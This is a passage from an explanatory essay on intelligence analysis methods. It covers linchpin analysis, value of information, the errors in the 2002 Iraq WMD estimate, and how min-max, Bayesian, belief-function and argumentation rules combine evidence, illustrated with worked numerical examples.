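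Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate from 1993 to 1995, addressed this problem with what became known as *linchpin analysis*. The analyst names the few factors the conclusion depends on, called linchpins, and tells the reader which have little or no evidence. The analyst then looks for *triggers*, plausible events that would make a linchpin fail, and *signposts*, early signs that the conclusion needs revising. In 1990, a trigger might have been a fall in the oil price that left Iraq unable to pay its war debts, and a signpost might have been troops massing near Kuwait.

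The assumption about Iraq was partly true, though, because the war with Iran had ruined the country's finances. The weak point was the warrant that an exhausted country avoids war, since a government with heavy debts and a large army has a motive to seize a rich neighbour. Analysts who asked only whether Iraq had recovered would have got the right answer and still missed the invasion.

### Which assumption decides the ranking?

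To find out which of the listed assumptions to worry about, the analyst changes them one at a time and sees whether the leading hypothesis changes.

Suppose Hakka has bought a large amount of a chemical used in both weapons and farming, and the only plausible explanations are that it is making weapons or making pesticide for its own farm. The case for weapons depends on three assumptions. This table uses invented figures to show the analyst's estimates of how probable the weapons hypothesis would be if each assumption were true and if it were false.

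| Assumption | Probability of the assumption | Weapons, if it is true | Weapons, if it is false | Weapons rank first if the assumption's probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hakka has funds for a laboratory | 65% | 85% | 0% | 59% |
| The chemistry graduate still belongs to the sect | 90% | 58% | 30% | 71% |
| The farm feeds only the sect's members | 75% | 56% | 53% | 0% |

Every row gives the same overall figure. For funds, it is 0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 0%, or 55%, which puts weapons ahead of pesticide by 55 to 45.

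The ranking depends on how likely Hakka is to have funds. The weapons hypothesis has a probability of 47% if the probability of funds is at the bottom of the "likely" range, and 60% if it is at the top. Two analysts could therefore agree that Hakka is "likely" to have funds and disagree about which hypothesis leads. The farm doesn't affect the ranking. The graduate matters less than the funds, because the weapons hypothesis leads as long as the probability that the sect kept its chemist is above 71%.

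The analyst should therefore look into the money next. The bank search described above has a 52% chance of finding funds, which would raise the probability of weapons to 85%, and a 48% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 23%. Either result would make clear which hypothesis leads. A visit to the farm would change almost nothing, whatever the visitors saw. But if getting the bank records requires a court order that takes a month, and a call to the graduate's parents takes five minutes, the analyst should call first, even though the call has only about a 10% chance of reversing the ranking.

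Changing one assumption at a time can miss cases where two fail together. In the canister example, the forced lock and the film made theft 86% probable, on the assumptions that employees seldom force locks and that rented trucks seldom come for innocent reasons. If the probability of a forced lock without a theft rises from 10% to 30%, theft is still the most probable explanation, at 67%. If only the probability of the film without a theft rises, from 10% to 40%, theft is still the most probable, at 60%. With both changes, misplacement becomes more probable than theft, at 42% to 33%. One event could produce both, such as a stock clearance that week in which staff hired trucks and broke open lockers whose keys they had lost. It therefore helps to ask what single cause could make several assumptions fail.

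### Putting a value on new information

In *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis*, Robinson (2021), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tries to calculate which item of information matters most. The paper uses a kind of model, introduced by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung in 1995, in which arguments attack one another. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if other arguments that stand defeat all its attackers. The value of an item already in the model is how much the results change when the analyst removes it, and the value of a possible new item is how much they change when the analyst adds it.

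Many earlier measures score information by how much it reduces uncertainty. Robinson avoids them for intelligence work because they favour whatever makes the leading hypothesis more certain, which invites confirmation bias. Robinson instead counts a change in either direction as valuable. The objection is fair when scoring a result that has already come in, but it does not apply when the analyst is choosing what to look for. If the analyst updates by Bayes' rule and averages over all possible search results, the expected reduction in uncertainty equals the expected change, when change is measured as Robinson measures it for uncertain evidence.

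The worked example is the tanker Aegean II, which armed men boarded off Somalia in August 2020. Robinson compares two hypotheses, that the men were pirates and that they were local police or militia. The men reportedly wore police uniforms, and local media reported that police had seized the ship. Each item has a probability of 65% and defeats the pirate hypothesis if it holds. The area's history of piracy is certain, and has a 50% chance of defeating the police hypothesis. The two hypotheses also attack each other, since only one can be true.

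The police hypothesis comes out at 44% and the pirate hypothesis at 6%. The police hypothesis stands when the history of piracy fails to defeat it (50%) and at least one of the other two items defeats the pirate hypothesis (88%), and half of 88% is 44%. The two figures don't add up to 100% because half the time neither hypothesis stands. They are the chances that each argument survives, not the chances that pirates or police boarded the ship.

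Robinson then asks what evidence to collect. A new item with a 50% chance of holding has a value of 0.113 if it attacks the police hypothesis and 0.029 if it attacks the media report, so the analyst should look for evidence against the police hypothesis. Removing the history of piracy has infinite value, because without it the pirate hypothesis drops to exactly zero. The infinity is a quirk of the formula, but it identifies the right item. Past piracy is consistent with police boarding a ship, but it is a reason to give pirates a higher prior probability. The analysis looks unstable mainly because it counts this prior as contrary evidence.

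The port authority said nobody had hijacked the ship. Police had boarded it for an inspection while it drifted, waiting for technical help. The police hypothesis was closer to the truth, though police had not seized the ship.

Robinson concedes that the probabilities in the example are arbitrary, that the model assumes independent evidence, and that the analyst must still weigh the value of an item against the cost and risk of collecting it. Independence is doubtful even in this example, since a reporter may have heard about the police from someone who saw the uniforms. The 0.113 is also only the value of *finding* evidence against the police hypothesis, and an analyst choosing where to look needs to know how likely the search is to find any. The value of the bank search, by contrast, accounts for both possible results, each weighted by its probability.

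Ronald Howard introduced the idea of a value of information in decision theory in 1966. In that field, information has value only if it could change what somebody does. Suppose the police would raid Hakka whenever weapons were at least 20% probable. The bank search might reverse the ranking of the hypotheses, but it would have no value to the police, because they would raid at 23% as well as at 85%.

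### The weight of the evidence

The analyst who calls the weapons hypothesis 55% probable has checked hardly anything. Another analyst might see the accounts, interview the graduate, walk round the farm and also arrive at 55%. The second analyst's argument has more of what John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called *weight*. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight, because the conclusion then has more evidence behind it. Keynes was unsure how important the idea was, and he knew of no principle for deciding how much weight to gather before acting.

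The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought missing evidence called for a separate kind of probability, which he named Baconian after Francis Bacon. It has its own rule for combining the parts of an argument, and it grades a hypothesis by the relevant tests it has passed. An untested hypothesis therefore has no support, whereas ordinary probability might give it 50%. Cohen's best-known example is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. If the organisers sue a spectator at random, the probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely than not. Yet it seems wrong to rule against him when nobody has checked anything about him in particular, such as whether he has a ticket stub.

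Tecuci and colleagues want a separate judgement of confidence because the answers to the open questions may favour a rival of the leading hypothesis.

A Bayesian can reply that ordinary probability already covers this. If every possible bias was equally probable at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50% both for a coin that has never been tossed and for one that has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. If each coin now lands heads, the probability of another head rises to 67% for the first and 50.05% for the second. On this view, weight is how little a probability would move with more evidence, and anyone with a full set of probabilities can calculate it. The first analyst's 55% could soon be 85% or 23%, while the second analyst's will hardly change.

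The reply also corrects the mistake of lowering a probability because the evidence is thin. The probabilities that would follow from the two possible results of the bank search, weighted by the chance of each result, average 55%. If an analyst expects the search to lower the probability on average, they should lower it now. If they only don't know which way the search will move it, they should leave it unchanged and describe the uncertainty separately.

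The reply seems right, and it improves on counting unanswered questions, because ten trivial questions matter less than one about the money. But the calculation only covers questions the analyst has thought of. It also describes the analyst's own beliefs, so a reader who receives only "55%" cannot tell whether the figure is well supported.

There is a good case for reporting both the probability and the confidence in it, even if the Bayesian is right. The US directive on analytic standards also requires both. Giving the reason for low confidence is more useful than just writing "low confidence". For Hakka, the analyst could write that weapons are slightly more likely than pesticide, that nobody has yet seen the sect's accounts, and that a bank search could move the probability to 85% or 23%.

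### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint judgement, on Iraq's weapons. They concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had biological and chemical weapons, with a chemical stockpile of perhaps 500 metric tons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991, no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical one.

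The Senate Intelligence Committee published an inquiry into the error in July 2004, and the WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed, reported in 2005. *Case Study*, the Commission's chapter on Iraq, doesn't fault the analysts' starting point. Iraq had used chemical weapons and had failed to account for stocks it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies had also discovered that its secret nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought. Given that record, it was reasonable to hypothesise that Iraq probably still had such weapons. Over the years, however, the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption".

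Analysts then began to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the Commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. The United States had no human source reporting on these weapons from inside Iraq after 1998, so this condition was very unlikely to be met. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, analysts kept assumptions largely carried over from the early 1990s even after UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no banned stocks. They treated informants who denied that the weapons existed as lying or ignorant and those who reported weapons as valuable, so no number of interviews could lower the probability that Iraq had weapons.

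The dispute over aluminium tubes was similar. Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes, and most agencies thought it wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. But Iraq would have said so whether it was lying or telling the truth, so the statement had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should have hardly changed the odds. The matching dimensions were much more probable if the tubes were for rockets than if they were for centrifuges.

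Analysts then built new judgements on old ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments", which the Senate committee called *layering*. In the committee's clearest example, analysts took the presence of a certain tanker truck at a site as a possible sign of chemical or biological activity. From this they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons between depots in spring 2002, and from that they judged that it had restarted production and added much of its stockpile within the last year. If each of the three inferences had a 70% probability, given that the earlier ones were right, the probability that all three were right would be 34%. Readers of the estimate saw only the final judgement. A post-war review concluded that the activity at the depots was unrelated to chemical weapons.

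*Case Study* reports that satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites in Iraq more than doubled from 2001 to 2002 and included ammunition depots that satellites had not regularly photographed before. This would not have shown up in any diagram of the argument. The analysts didn't know how much coverage had grown. They saw more activity in the pictures and inferred that Iraq was doing more, on the unstated warrant that coverage had stayed the same. Much of the apparent increase in activity may have come from having more pictures.

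Analysts also based judgments about one subject on judgments about another. One chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Detailed reports of mobile biological laboratories then persuaded them that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Nearly all of those reports came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made them up. An argument diagram would have shown the same source at the bottom of both the biological and chemical branches. The President's daily briefings had a similar fault, since a series of articles on one topic looked like confirmation even when they all relied on a single source.

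Checking the assumptions might not have reversed the conclusion. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stockpiles to get sanctions lifted, while obstructing inspectors so as to look strong. The analysts never considered that he might have given up the weapons and kept behaving as if he had them. The Commission doubts they would have believed this even if they had considered it, but says they should have been "less wrong" and more open about what they did not know. They could have written that Iraq had probably kept some chemical and biological weapons, that they inferred this mostly from its past conduct and gaps in its accounts, and that they had almost no direct evidence from the previous four years. Instead, they wrote that Iraq "has" them. They did label the nuclear judgement "moderate confidence", but readers could not tell from this how much weaker the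 case would be if the tubes were for rockets.

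## How are the strengths of the parts combined into one probability?

The Iraq analysts drew a chain of three inferences from one tanker truck. If each inference has a probability of 70%, multiplying the probabilities gives 34%. Cogent, the diagram program from Tecuci's group, rates a chain by its weakest link, so the judgement would stay at 70%. The same argument can therefore look probably true or probably false, depending on the rule.

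### The min-max rule

Cogent works from the bottom of the diagram upwards and combines the ratings as follows:

- The inferential force of an item of evidence is the smaller of its credibility and its relevance.
- A conjunction gets the probability of its weakest part.
- When several items of evidence or lines of argument support the same statement, only the strongest counts.
- The program combines the evidence for a statement and the evidence against it separately, then balances the two.

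In the Hakka argument, Boicu and colleagues rated the report of a chemistry degree "very likely" (80% to 95%) to be true and its relevance to expertise "likely" (55% to 70%). The claim "Hakka has the expertise" takes the lower of these ratings, "likely", which is also how they rated their assumption about funds. If the analyst rates the production materials and the remaining steps "likely" or better, "Hakka has chemical weapons" is also "likely".

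New evidence can have surprisingly little effect under this rule. Proof that the sect has funds would leave the conclusion at "likely", because expertise is still only "likely". Proof of expertise alone would also leave it at "likely", because the funds would still be uncertain. When two parts tie for weakest, settling only one of them doesn't change the result, although an analyst would then be much surer of the whole argument.

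Tecuci and colleagues justify the minimum by saying that evidence must be both very relevant and very believable to convince anyone, and the maximum by saying that one convincing item is enough. Their earlier program, TIACRITIS, also let the analyst combine sub-hypotheses by an average or a weighted sum, linear rules of a kind that researchers have tested on forecasts. An average is a poor choice when every part is necessary. If expertise and materials are each 90% probable and the sect certainly has no money, the average is 60%, even though the sect cannot make the weapons without money.

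*Recognizing and Countering Biases in Intelligence Analysis with TIACRITIS* (Tecuci, Schum and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of the final step. The favouring evidence makes a hypothesis "almost certain", the disfavouring evidence makes its denial "likely", and the hypothesis is rated "very likely" on balance. Bayes' rule gives much the same answer, 95%, if we start from even odds and take "almost certain" as 97% and "likely" as 62%. But the program counts only the strongest item against the hypothesis, so it would reach the same verdict if seven independent items each made the denial "likely". Bayes' rule would then put the hypothesis at 51%.

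The same paper also applies the minimum to people who pass on evidence. In its example, an informant code-named Wallflower reports to a case officer, Bob, who records the report. Husam translates it, and Marsha edits it and transmits it to the analyst. The analyst receives an accurate account only if Wallflower is right and the recording, translation, editing and transmission are all sound. If each of these five has a 90% chance, the minimum gives the report a credibility of 90%, the same as if Wallflower had spoken to the analyst directly. If errors at the five stages are independent, the chance of no error is 59%. The report could still be true after an error, since a clumsy translation may leave the main point intact, but three intermediaries should presumably add some doubt.

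### The same arguments in probability theory

To redo the Hakka calculation, take the middle of each range: 88% for the report's credibility and 62% for the chance that Hakka has the expertise if the report is true. Probability theory also needs a number that Cogent does not ask for, the chance that Hakka has the expertise if the report is false. Suppose it is 20%, since the sect might have another chemist. Then

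probability of expertise = 0.88 × 0.62 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.57

The minimum rule gives 62%, so the error is small, but it grows when the source is less credible. With a credibility of 55%, the sum gives 43% and the minimum gives 55%. The analyst would then call expertise slightly more likely than not when it is probably missing.

The errors grow faster with conjunctions. If expertise, materials and funds are independent and each has a probability of 60%, the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The minimum rule gives 60%, and would give the same for ten such parts.

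With supporting evidence, the maximum rule instead gives too low a probability. Suppose a hypothesis starts at even odds and two independent sources each triple the odds. One source brings it to 3 to 1, or 75%, and both bring it to 9 to 1, or 90%. The maximum rule gives 75% however many such sources agree. Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018), in *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*, describe the common intuition that agreement between two fairly reliable, independent witnesses should raise the probability much more than either witness alone.

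The reports that preceded the September 2001 attacks show a weakness of taking the maximum. *Intelligence Analysis*, Tecuci and Schum's textbook, describes a European report that terrorists planned to attack the World Trade Center with airliners, and reports from American flying schools about students who paid cash and wanted to learn only how to steer large aircraft. Each was easy to dismiss alone, because threats arrive daily and flying schools sometimes get odd students. Together they suggested a specific plot, but an analyst who kept only the stronger of the two would lose the support they gave in combination.

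### When two witnesses overlap

Most pairs of sources are neither fully independent nor copies of each other. Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane analyzed such a pair from the trial of Sacco and Vanzetti. Pelser, a factory worker, testified that he looked out of a window and saw Sacco at the scene when the payroll guard was shot. Wade, who was in the street, would say only that he saw a man who looked like Sacco (Schum, 2013, *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*).

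Schum's formula for Pelser's testimony uses three judged probabilities: that Sacco was at the scene if he did not shoot the guard, that Pelser would report him if he was there (the hit rate), and that Pelser would report him if he was not there (the false-positive rate). Suppose these are 10%, 70% and 10%. If Sacco was guilty, he must have been there, so the chance of this testimony is 70%. If he was innocent, the chance is 16%: 7% that he was there and Pelser reported him, plus 9% that he was not there and Pelser reported him by mistake. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.16, or about 4.4.

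Cogent's single credibility rating does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. The ratio would rise from 4.4 to only 5.3 if Pelser never missed a man who was there, but to 10 if he never reported a man who was absent.

Suppose Wade has the same two error rates, and there was a 20% chance that a man resembling Sacco was at the scene if Sacco was not. Wade's testimony alone has a likelihood ratio of 2.6. After Pelser has testified, that ratio falls to 1.6, because evidence that Sacco was there is also evidence that a man resembling him was there. If Pelser were infallible, Wade's testimony would add nothing. Together, the two testimonies have a ratio of 7.1, compared with 11.4 if they are treated as independent and 4.4 under the maximum rule, which keeps only the stronger. The maximum rule is therefore too cautious here, though it is exactly right when the evidence is fully redundant.

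### The Fréchet bounds

The probabilities of the parts alone determine only a range for the probability of the whole. The ends of this range are called the *Fréchet bounds*. Suppose that out of 100 sects, 60 have expertise, 60 have materials and 60 have funds. If the same 60 sects have all three, the chance that a randomly chosen sect has them all is 60%. But that chance could also be zero, because 40 sects lack expertise, 40 lack materials and 40 lack funds, so every sect could lack at least one.

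For any statements A and B:

- The probability of "A and B" is at most the smaller of the two probabilities. It is at least their sum minus 1, or zero if that is negative.
- The probability of "A or B" is at least the larger of the two probabilities. It is at most their sum, or 1 if the sum is greater.

If the more probable part of a disjunction has a probability of 70%, for example, the disjunction is at least 70% probable. *Probable Probabilities* gives a case in which the rules allow any probability from 70% to 100%.

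The minimum rule thus always gives a conjunction the highest probability it can have, and the maximum rule always gives a disjunction the lowest. Suppose there is a 60% probability that Hakka develops weapons and a 30% probability that it bought them. The maximum rule gives a 60% probability that Hakka has weapons by one route or the other. The true probability is 72% if the two routes are independent and 90% if they are mutually exclusive.

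The bounds do not apply to two reports of the same fact, although Cogent uses the maximum for those as well. Two witnesses may each bring the probability of a claim to 75%, but if their accounts match word for word, the analyst may suspect that the witnesses rehearsed together and believe the claim less than after hearing either one alone.

The choice of rule matters little when the parts are nearly certain. If two parts are each 95% likely, the probability that both are true is between 90% and 95%. If each is 60% likely, that probability can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so the choice of rule matters much more.

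### When the rule reverses the ranking

Suppose the weapons hypothesis needs three parts, each with a probability of 60%, and the rival hypothesis is a single statement at 55%. The minimum rule gives the weapons hypothesis 60%, which ranks it first. If the parts are independent, its probability is about 22%, which ranks it second. The minimum rule favours more elaborate hypotheses because adding a part doesn't lower the result unless that part is weaker than all the existing ones.

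Strong dependence between the parts could justify the minimum rule's ranking. The weapons hypothesis would rank first if Hakka, once it had the expertise, had a more than 92% chance of also having both the materials and the funds.

The maximum rule can reverse a ranking too. Suppose theft and misplacement of the canister start at even odds. One item multiplies the odds of theft by 4, which alone would make it 80% probable. Two others each multiply the odds of misplacement by 3, and either alone would make it 75% probable. The maximum rule ranks theft first, 80% to 75%. If the two misplacement items are independent, misplacement leads by 9 to 4, with a probability of 69%. If one repeats the other, theft leads by 4 to 3, the same ranking as under the maximum rule. An analyst therefore needs to find out whether the two items have a common source before trusting either ranking.

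Multiplication can be just as misleading when analysts assume independence without checking. Stefaniak and Urbaniak describe the case of Sally Clark, an English mother whose two infant sons died. An expert witness put the chance of one sudden infant death in such a family at 1 in 8,500, squared it, and told the court that the chance of two was about 1 in 73 million. Squaring is valid only if the deaths are independent, but siblings share genes and a home. If a first death raised the chance of a second to 1 in 100, the chance of two would be 1 in 850,000, almost 90 times as high. The court convicted Clark partly on this figure, and she was freed only on a second appeal.

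### Rivals that are each more likely than not

Tecuci and colleagues assess each competing hypothesis in the same way and then pick the most likely one, but the ratings need not add up to 100%. Suppose the film and the lock make theft 88% probable, and a clerk's memory of moving a canister makes misplacement 62% probable. Both hypotheses are then rated more likely than not, although at most one can be true.

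Philosophers show what is wrong with such numbers by turning them into a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. An analyst who believed both figures would pay 88 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if somebody stole the canister, and 62 cents for one that pays a dollar if somebody misplaced it. The two tickets cost $1.50 together and can never pay more than a dollar.

The ratings can still put the rivals in the right order, but they mislead a reader who sees only one of them. Someone told that misplacement is "likely" will reasonably take it to be more probable than its rivals. Dividing each figure by their total gives 59% and 41%, which add up to 100% but still leave misplacement too high. It is better to count the evidence for theft as evidence against misplacement, and vice versa. Starting from even odds, the film and the lock favour theft by about 7.3 to 1, and the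 clerk favours misplacement by about 1.6 to 1. Together, they give theft a probability of 82% and misplacement 18%.

Cogent has a place for this, since every hypothesis can have arguments against it, but the analyst must fill it in for each rival.

### The case for min-max

Tecuci and colleagues defend this approach mainly on practical grounds. The program needs only the analyst's rating of each part in words, whereas full Bayesian methods require very large numbers of probability assessments. They also note that the law has always stated its standards of proof in words such as "beyond reasonable doubt", and that attempts to attach numbers to those standards have failed.

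This approach reflects Schum's view that no single calculus captures all five defects of evidence. In the graduate course syllabus *Alternative Systems of Probabilistic Reasoning* (Schum, 2012), he compares asking which system he prefers to asking whether someone prefers a saw or a hammer. Bayes' rule suits evidence that fits several answers to different degrees. Fuzzy logic and belief functions can represent ambiguous evidence. Cohen's Baconian system is the only one of the four that measures how complete the evidence is. Cogent takes its words from fuzzy logic and uses the min-max rule that the fuzzy and Baconian systems share.

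Taking the minimum makes sense in both fuzzy logic and Cohen's system. Fuzzy logic deals with vague descriptions, not uncertain facts. If a man is fairly tall and fairly rich, calling him "tall and rich" is about as apt as either description alone. Cohen's grades count the tests a statement has passed, so if "Hakka has the expertise" has passed four tests of increasing severity and "Hakka has funds" has passed two, the conjunction has passed two.

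Cohen also rejects the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its denial must add up to 1. *The Probable and the Provable* (Cohen, 1977) argues that each side of a lawsuit puts forward a case that may be strong or weak in its own right, so one side does not automatically gain what the other loses. A vague rumour about where the accused spent the night, for instance, might give hardly any support to either side. Similarly, a hypothesis and its denial can both receive Cogent's lowest rating, "lacking support".

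Cohen's best-known argument against multiplying is also about a court case. A claimant has to prove two independent claims and proves each to a probability of 70%. The chance that both are true is 49%, so the claimant seems to lose despite proving every part of the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, common law systems arguably hold that proving each part proves the whole, and the minimum rule is consistent with this.

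Schwartz and Sober, in *The Conjunction Problem*, reply that neither logic nor most jury instructions make proof of each part sufficient. They add that most facts within one claim depend on each other, which narrows the gap between the probability of each part and the probability of both. Cheng instead compares the claimant's story with each alternative separately. "Both true", at 49%, then beats "only the first" and "only the second", at 21% each, and "neither", at 9%. Urbaniak objects that "not both", at 51%, still beats it. For an analyst, the relevant figure depends on what the reader needs to know. For a minister who will act only if Hakka has both the expertise and the funds, it is 49%, regardless of how a court would treat it.

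The practical defence of the minimum seems weak, because multiplying the probabilities of three parts takes the same three numbers as finding the smallest. Both methods are simpler than a full model of how the parts depend on each other. The minimum is safer in one respect, since multiplying many rough estimates can make a sound argument look weak only because the analyst described it in detail. But the min-max rule produces grades of support, and Cogent prints percentages beside them. A grade of "likely" means that no part of the argument is weaker than likely. An analyst who reads it as a 55% to 70% chance of weapons may be wrong by a factor of three.

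### Bayesian networks

Valtorta and colleagues converted Heuer's matrix into a Bayesian network, which replaces the blanket assumptions of independence or complete overlap with explicit judgements. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the variables whose arrows point to it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Hakka has a rich backer who would pay for laboratory equipment as well as running costs. Funds and materials are each 90% probable with a backer and 30% probable without one. Overall, each is then 60% probable, as before. Expertise is also 60% probable and does not depend on the backer.

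| | Probability | Chance of funds and materials | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakka has a backer | 50% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 40.5% |
| Hakka has no backer | 50% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 4.5% |
| Total | | | 45% |

Multiplying by the 60% for expertise gives a combined probability of 27% for all three parts. Assuming the parts are independent would give 22%, and the minimum rule would give 60%. Adding the backer here would change the ranking only against a rival hypothesis with a probability between 22% and 27%, so an analyst whose leading rival is at 55% could leave the backer out.

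In the network, evidence about one branch can also change the probability of another. If investigators find that Hakka has money, the probability of a backer rises from 50% to 75%, which raises the probability of materials from 60% to 75%. The joint probability of all three parts is then 45%. If the parts were independent, it would be 36%, and the weapons hypothesis would rank below a rival at 40% instead of above it. Min-max cannot use evidence from one branch in another because it rates each branch separately.

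The drawback is the number of judgements an analyst must make. This small network needs six, and the table for a fifth variable, "Hakka develops weapons", would have eight rows, one for each combination of the three parts. The arrows reduce the work, because without them an analyst would have to give the probability of every combination of variables, which takes 31 numbers for five variables and 1,023 for ten. Users also need training before they can build a network, which was one of the difficulties facing BARD, a Monash University program for teams of analysts.

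Schum and Kadane used network software when equations like those for Pelser and Wade became too complicated. One network concerned the bullet that killed the guard. The prosecution said it came from the Colt pistol Sacco was carrying at his arrest, and that Sacco fired this pistol during the robbery. Neither claim alone would show that Sacco killed the guard, since somebody else might have fired the Colt, or Sacco might have fired it without hitting the guard.

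Suppose that if Sacco was guilty, there was an 80% chance that both claims were true and a 20% chance that neither was. If he was innocent, each had a 10% chance of being true, independently of the other. Each claim then has a likelihood ratio of 8, but the two together have a ratio of 80. Multiplying the separate ratios gives only 64, and the maximum rule gives 8.

No statistics exist for such numbers, so Schum says they should rest on *ancillary* evidence, which bears on the strength of other evidence and not directly on guilt. Of the 395 items he and Kadane examined, 231 were ancillary. For example, a colleague testified that Pelser had dived under a workbench when the shooting started, which matters a great deal in judging how often Pelser would be right about who shot the guard. Schum adds that software hides the calculation from its users, so he prefers written-out formulas when the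 case is simple enough and someone has to explain the result.

### Belief functions

In probability theory, an analyst must divide 100% among the answers even when the evidence gives no basis for choosing the shares. With *belief functions*, developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, the analyst can give some of the total to a group of answers without dividing it further. Pope and Jøsang's "opinions", which include a share for uncertainty, are a simple version.

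Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the forced lock points to theft, and a 40% chance that it means nothing, because an employee had lost the key. The 60% goes to "stolen", and the 40% goes to "stolen, misplaced or in use". A colleague then says that she saw the canister on the wrong shelf, and the analyst gives her a 50% chance of being reliable and a 50% chance of having seen nothing useful. If the two items are independent, there are four possibilities:

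| | The colleague is reliable (50%) | The colleague's report means nothing (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| The lock points to theft (60%) | Contradiction: 30% | Stolen: 30% |
| The lock means nothing (40%) | Misplaced: 20% | Any of the three: 20% |

The two items cannot both be right, so Dempster's rule discards the 30% assigned to the contradiction and divides each remaining share by 70%. "Stolen" gets 43%, "misplaced" 29%, and "any of the three" 29%. The *belief* in theft is 43%, the share that definitely supports it. Its *plausibility* is 71%, the share that does not contradict it. Belief and plausibility are 29% and 57% for misplacement, and 0% and 29% for project use. These ranges show the order of the answers and how much that order could change.

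Supporting evidence accumulates in this system. If the film also pointed to theft with a 60% chance, the lock and the film together would give theft a belief of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%, whereas the maximum rule would give 60%.

A ranking by belief can differ from a ranking by plausibility. Suppose the evidence gives 30% to "stolen", 50% to "misplaced or in use" and 20% to all three answers together. Theft ranks first by belief, with 30% against zero for each rival, but last by plausibility, with 50% against 70% for each. An analyst who wants the answer with the most specific evidence would choose theft, while one who wants to keep every answer that might still be true would look at the others first. Calling an answer "likely" doesn't show which ranking was used, so the analyst should report both figures.

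Discarding contradictions can also give badly wrong results. If one source gives theft 99% and project use 1%, and another gives misplacement 99% and project use 1%, the only combination without a contradiction is project use, which therefore gets 100%. This happens because the calculation treats both sources as infallible about what they exclude. If each had left only 4% for "any of the three", taking it from its preferred answer, theft and misplacement would each get 48%.

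A large contradiction may instead be a sign that the true answer is not on the list. Some versions of the theory therefore do not redistribute the contradictory share, here 30%, among the listed answers. *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* (Fioretti, 2023) uses an extended version of the theory to represent the fear that something nobody has imagined may happen. Fioretti argues that ordinary probability is limited to the possibilities a person currently has in mind. The residual hypothesis "none of the listed answers" allows ordinary probability to represent that fear, though the analyst still has to assign that hypothesis a probability.

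### Probabilistic argumentation frameworks

The model that Robinson applied to the tanker Aegean II uses attacks between arguments instead of support. Each argument and each attack has a probability of being present. For every combination of present and absent arguments and attacks, the calculation determines which arguments stand. The probability of a hypothesis is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations in which it stands.

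The canister case can use the same numbers as before. "Stolen" and "misplaced" attack each other, because only one can be true. The forced lock attacks "misplaced" and is present with 60% probability. The colleague's report attacks "stolen" and is present with 50% probability.

| What is present | Probability | What stands |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and report | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | Neither hypothesis |
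| Lock only | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | Stolen |
| Report only | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | Misplaced |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | Neither hypothesis |

Theft stands 30% of the time, misplacement 20%, and neither 50%. The belief function table has the same 30% and 20% before Dempster's rule rescales them, so the two methods rank these hypotheses in the same order. But an analyst who reads the 30% as the probability of theft will think theft much less likely than the evidence suggests.

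The approach suits Heuer's matrix because each inconsistency becomes an attack, but it shares one of the matrix's weaknesses. Evidence that fits theft well but does not count against misplacement creates no attack, so it cannot affect the ranking. Later versions of the framework allow supporting evidence and dependence between arguments, but they require more judgements. The number of combinations doubles with every uncertain argument or attack, exceeding a million with twenty, so programs estimate the result for large diagrams by sampling combinations at random.

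The ranking can depend on how strong the attacks are. In Robinson's tanker case, the police hypothesis stood 44% of the time and the pirate hypothesis 6%. These figures assume a 50% chance that the area's history of piracy defeats the police hypothesis. The pirate hypothesis would rank higher only if that chance were above 88%. Without probabilities, every attack succeeds and the evidence defeats both hypotheses, so they cannot be ranked.

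## Does breaking a hypothesis into parts make the estimate more accurate?

The rules for combining ratings are based on the assumption that an analyst estimates a hypothesis more accurately by rating its parts than by rating the whole. There are two main arguments for this. Smaller questions, such as whether a member of Hakka has a chemistry degree, are easier to check. An analyst may also rate one part too high and another too low, so that the errors partly cancel.

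Errors in the parts cancel only partly when the analyst multiplies the parts together. Suppose an estimate has four parts, and the analyst typically gets each one wrong by a factor of 2. If all four errors point the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 16. If they are independent, the product is typically wrong by about a factor of 4, so even then splitting helps only if a direct guess would be wrong by more than that.

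### Experiments with quantities

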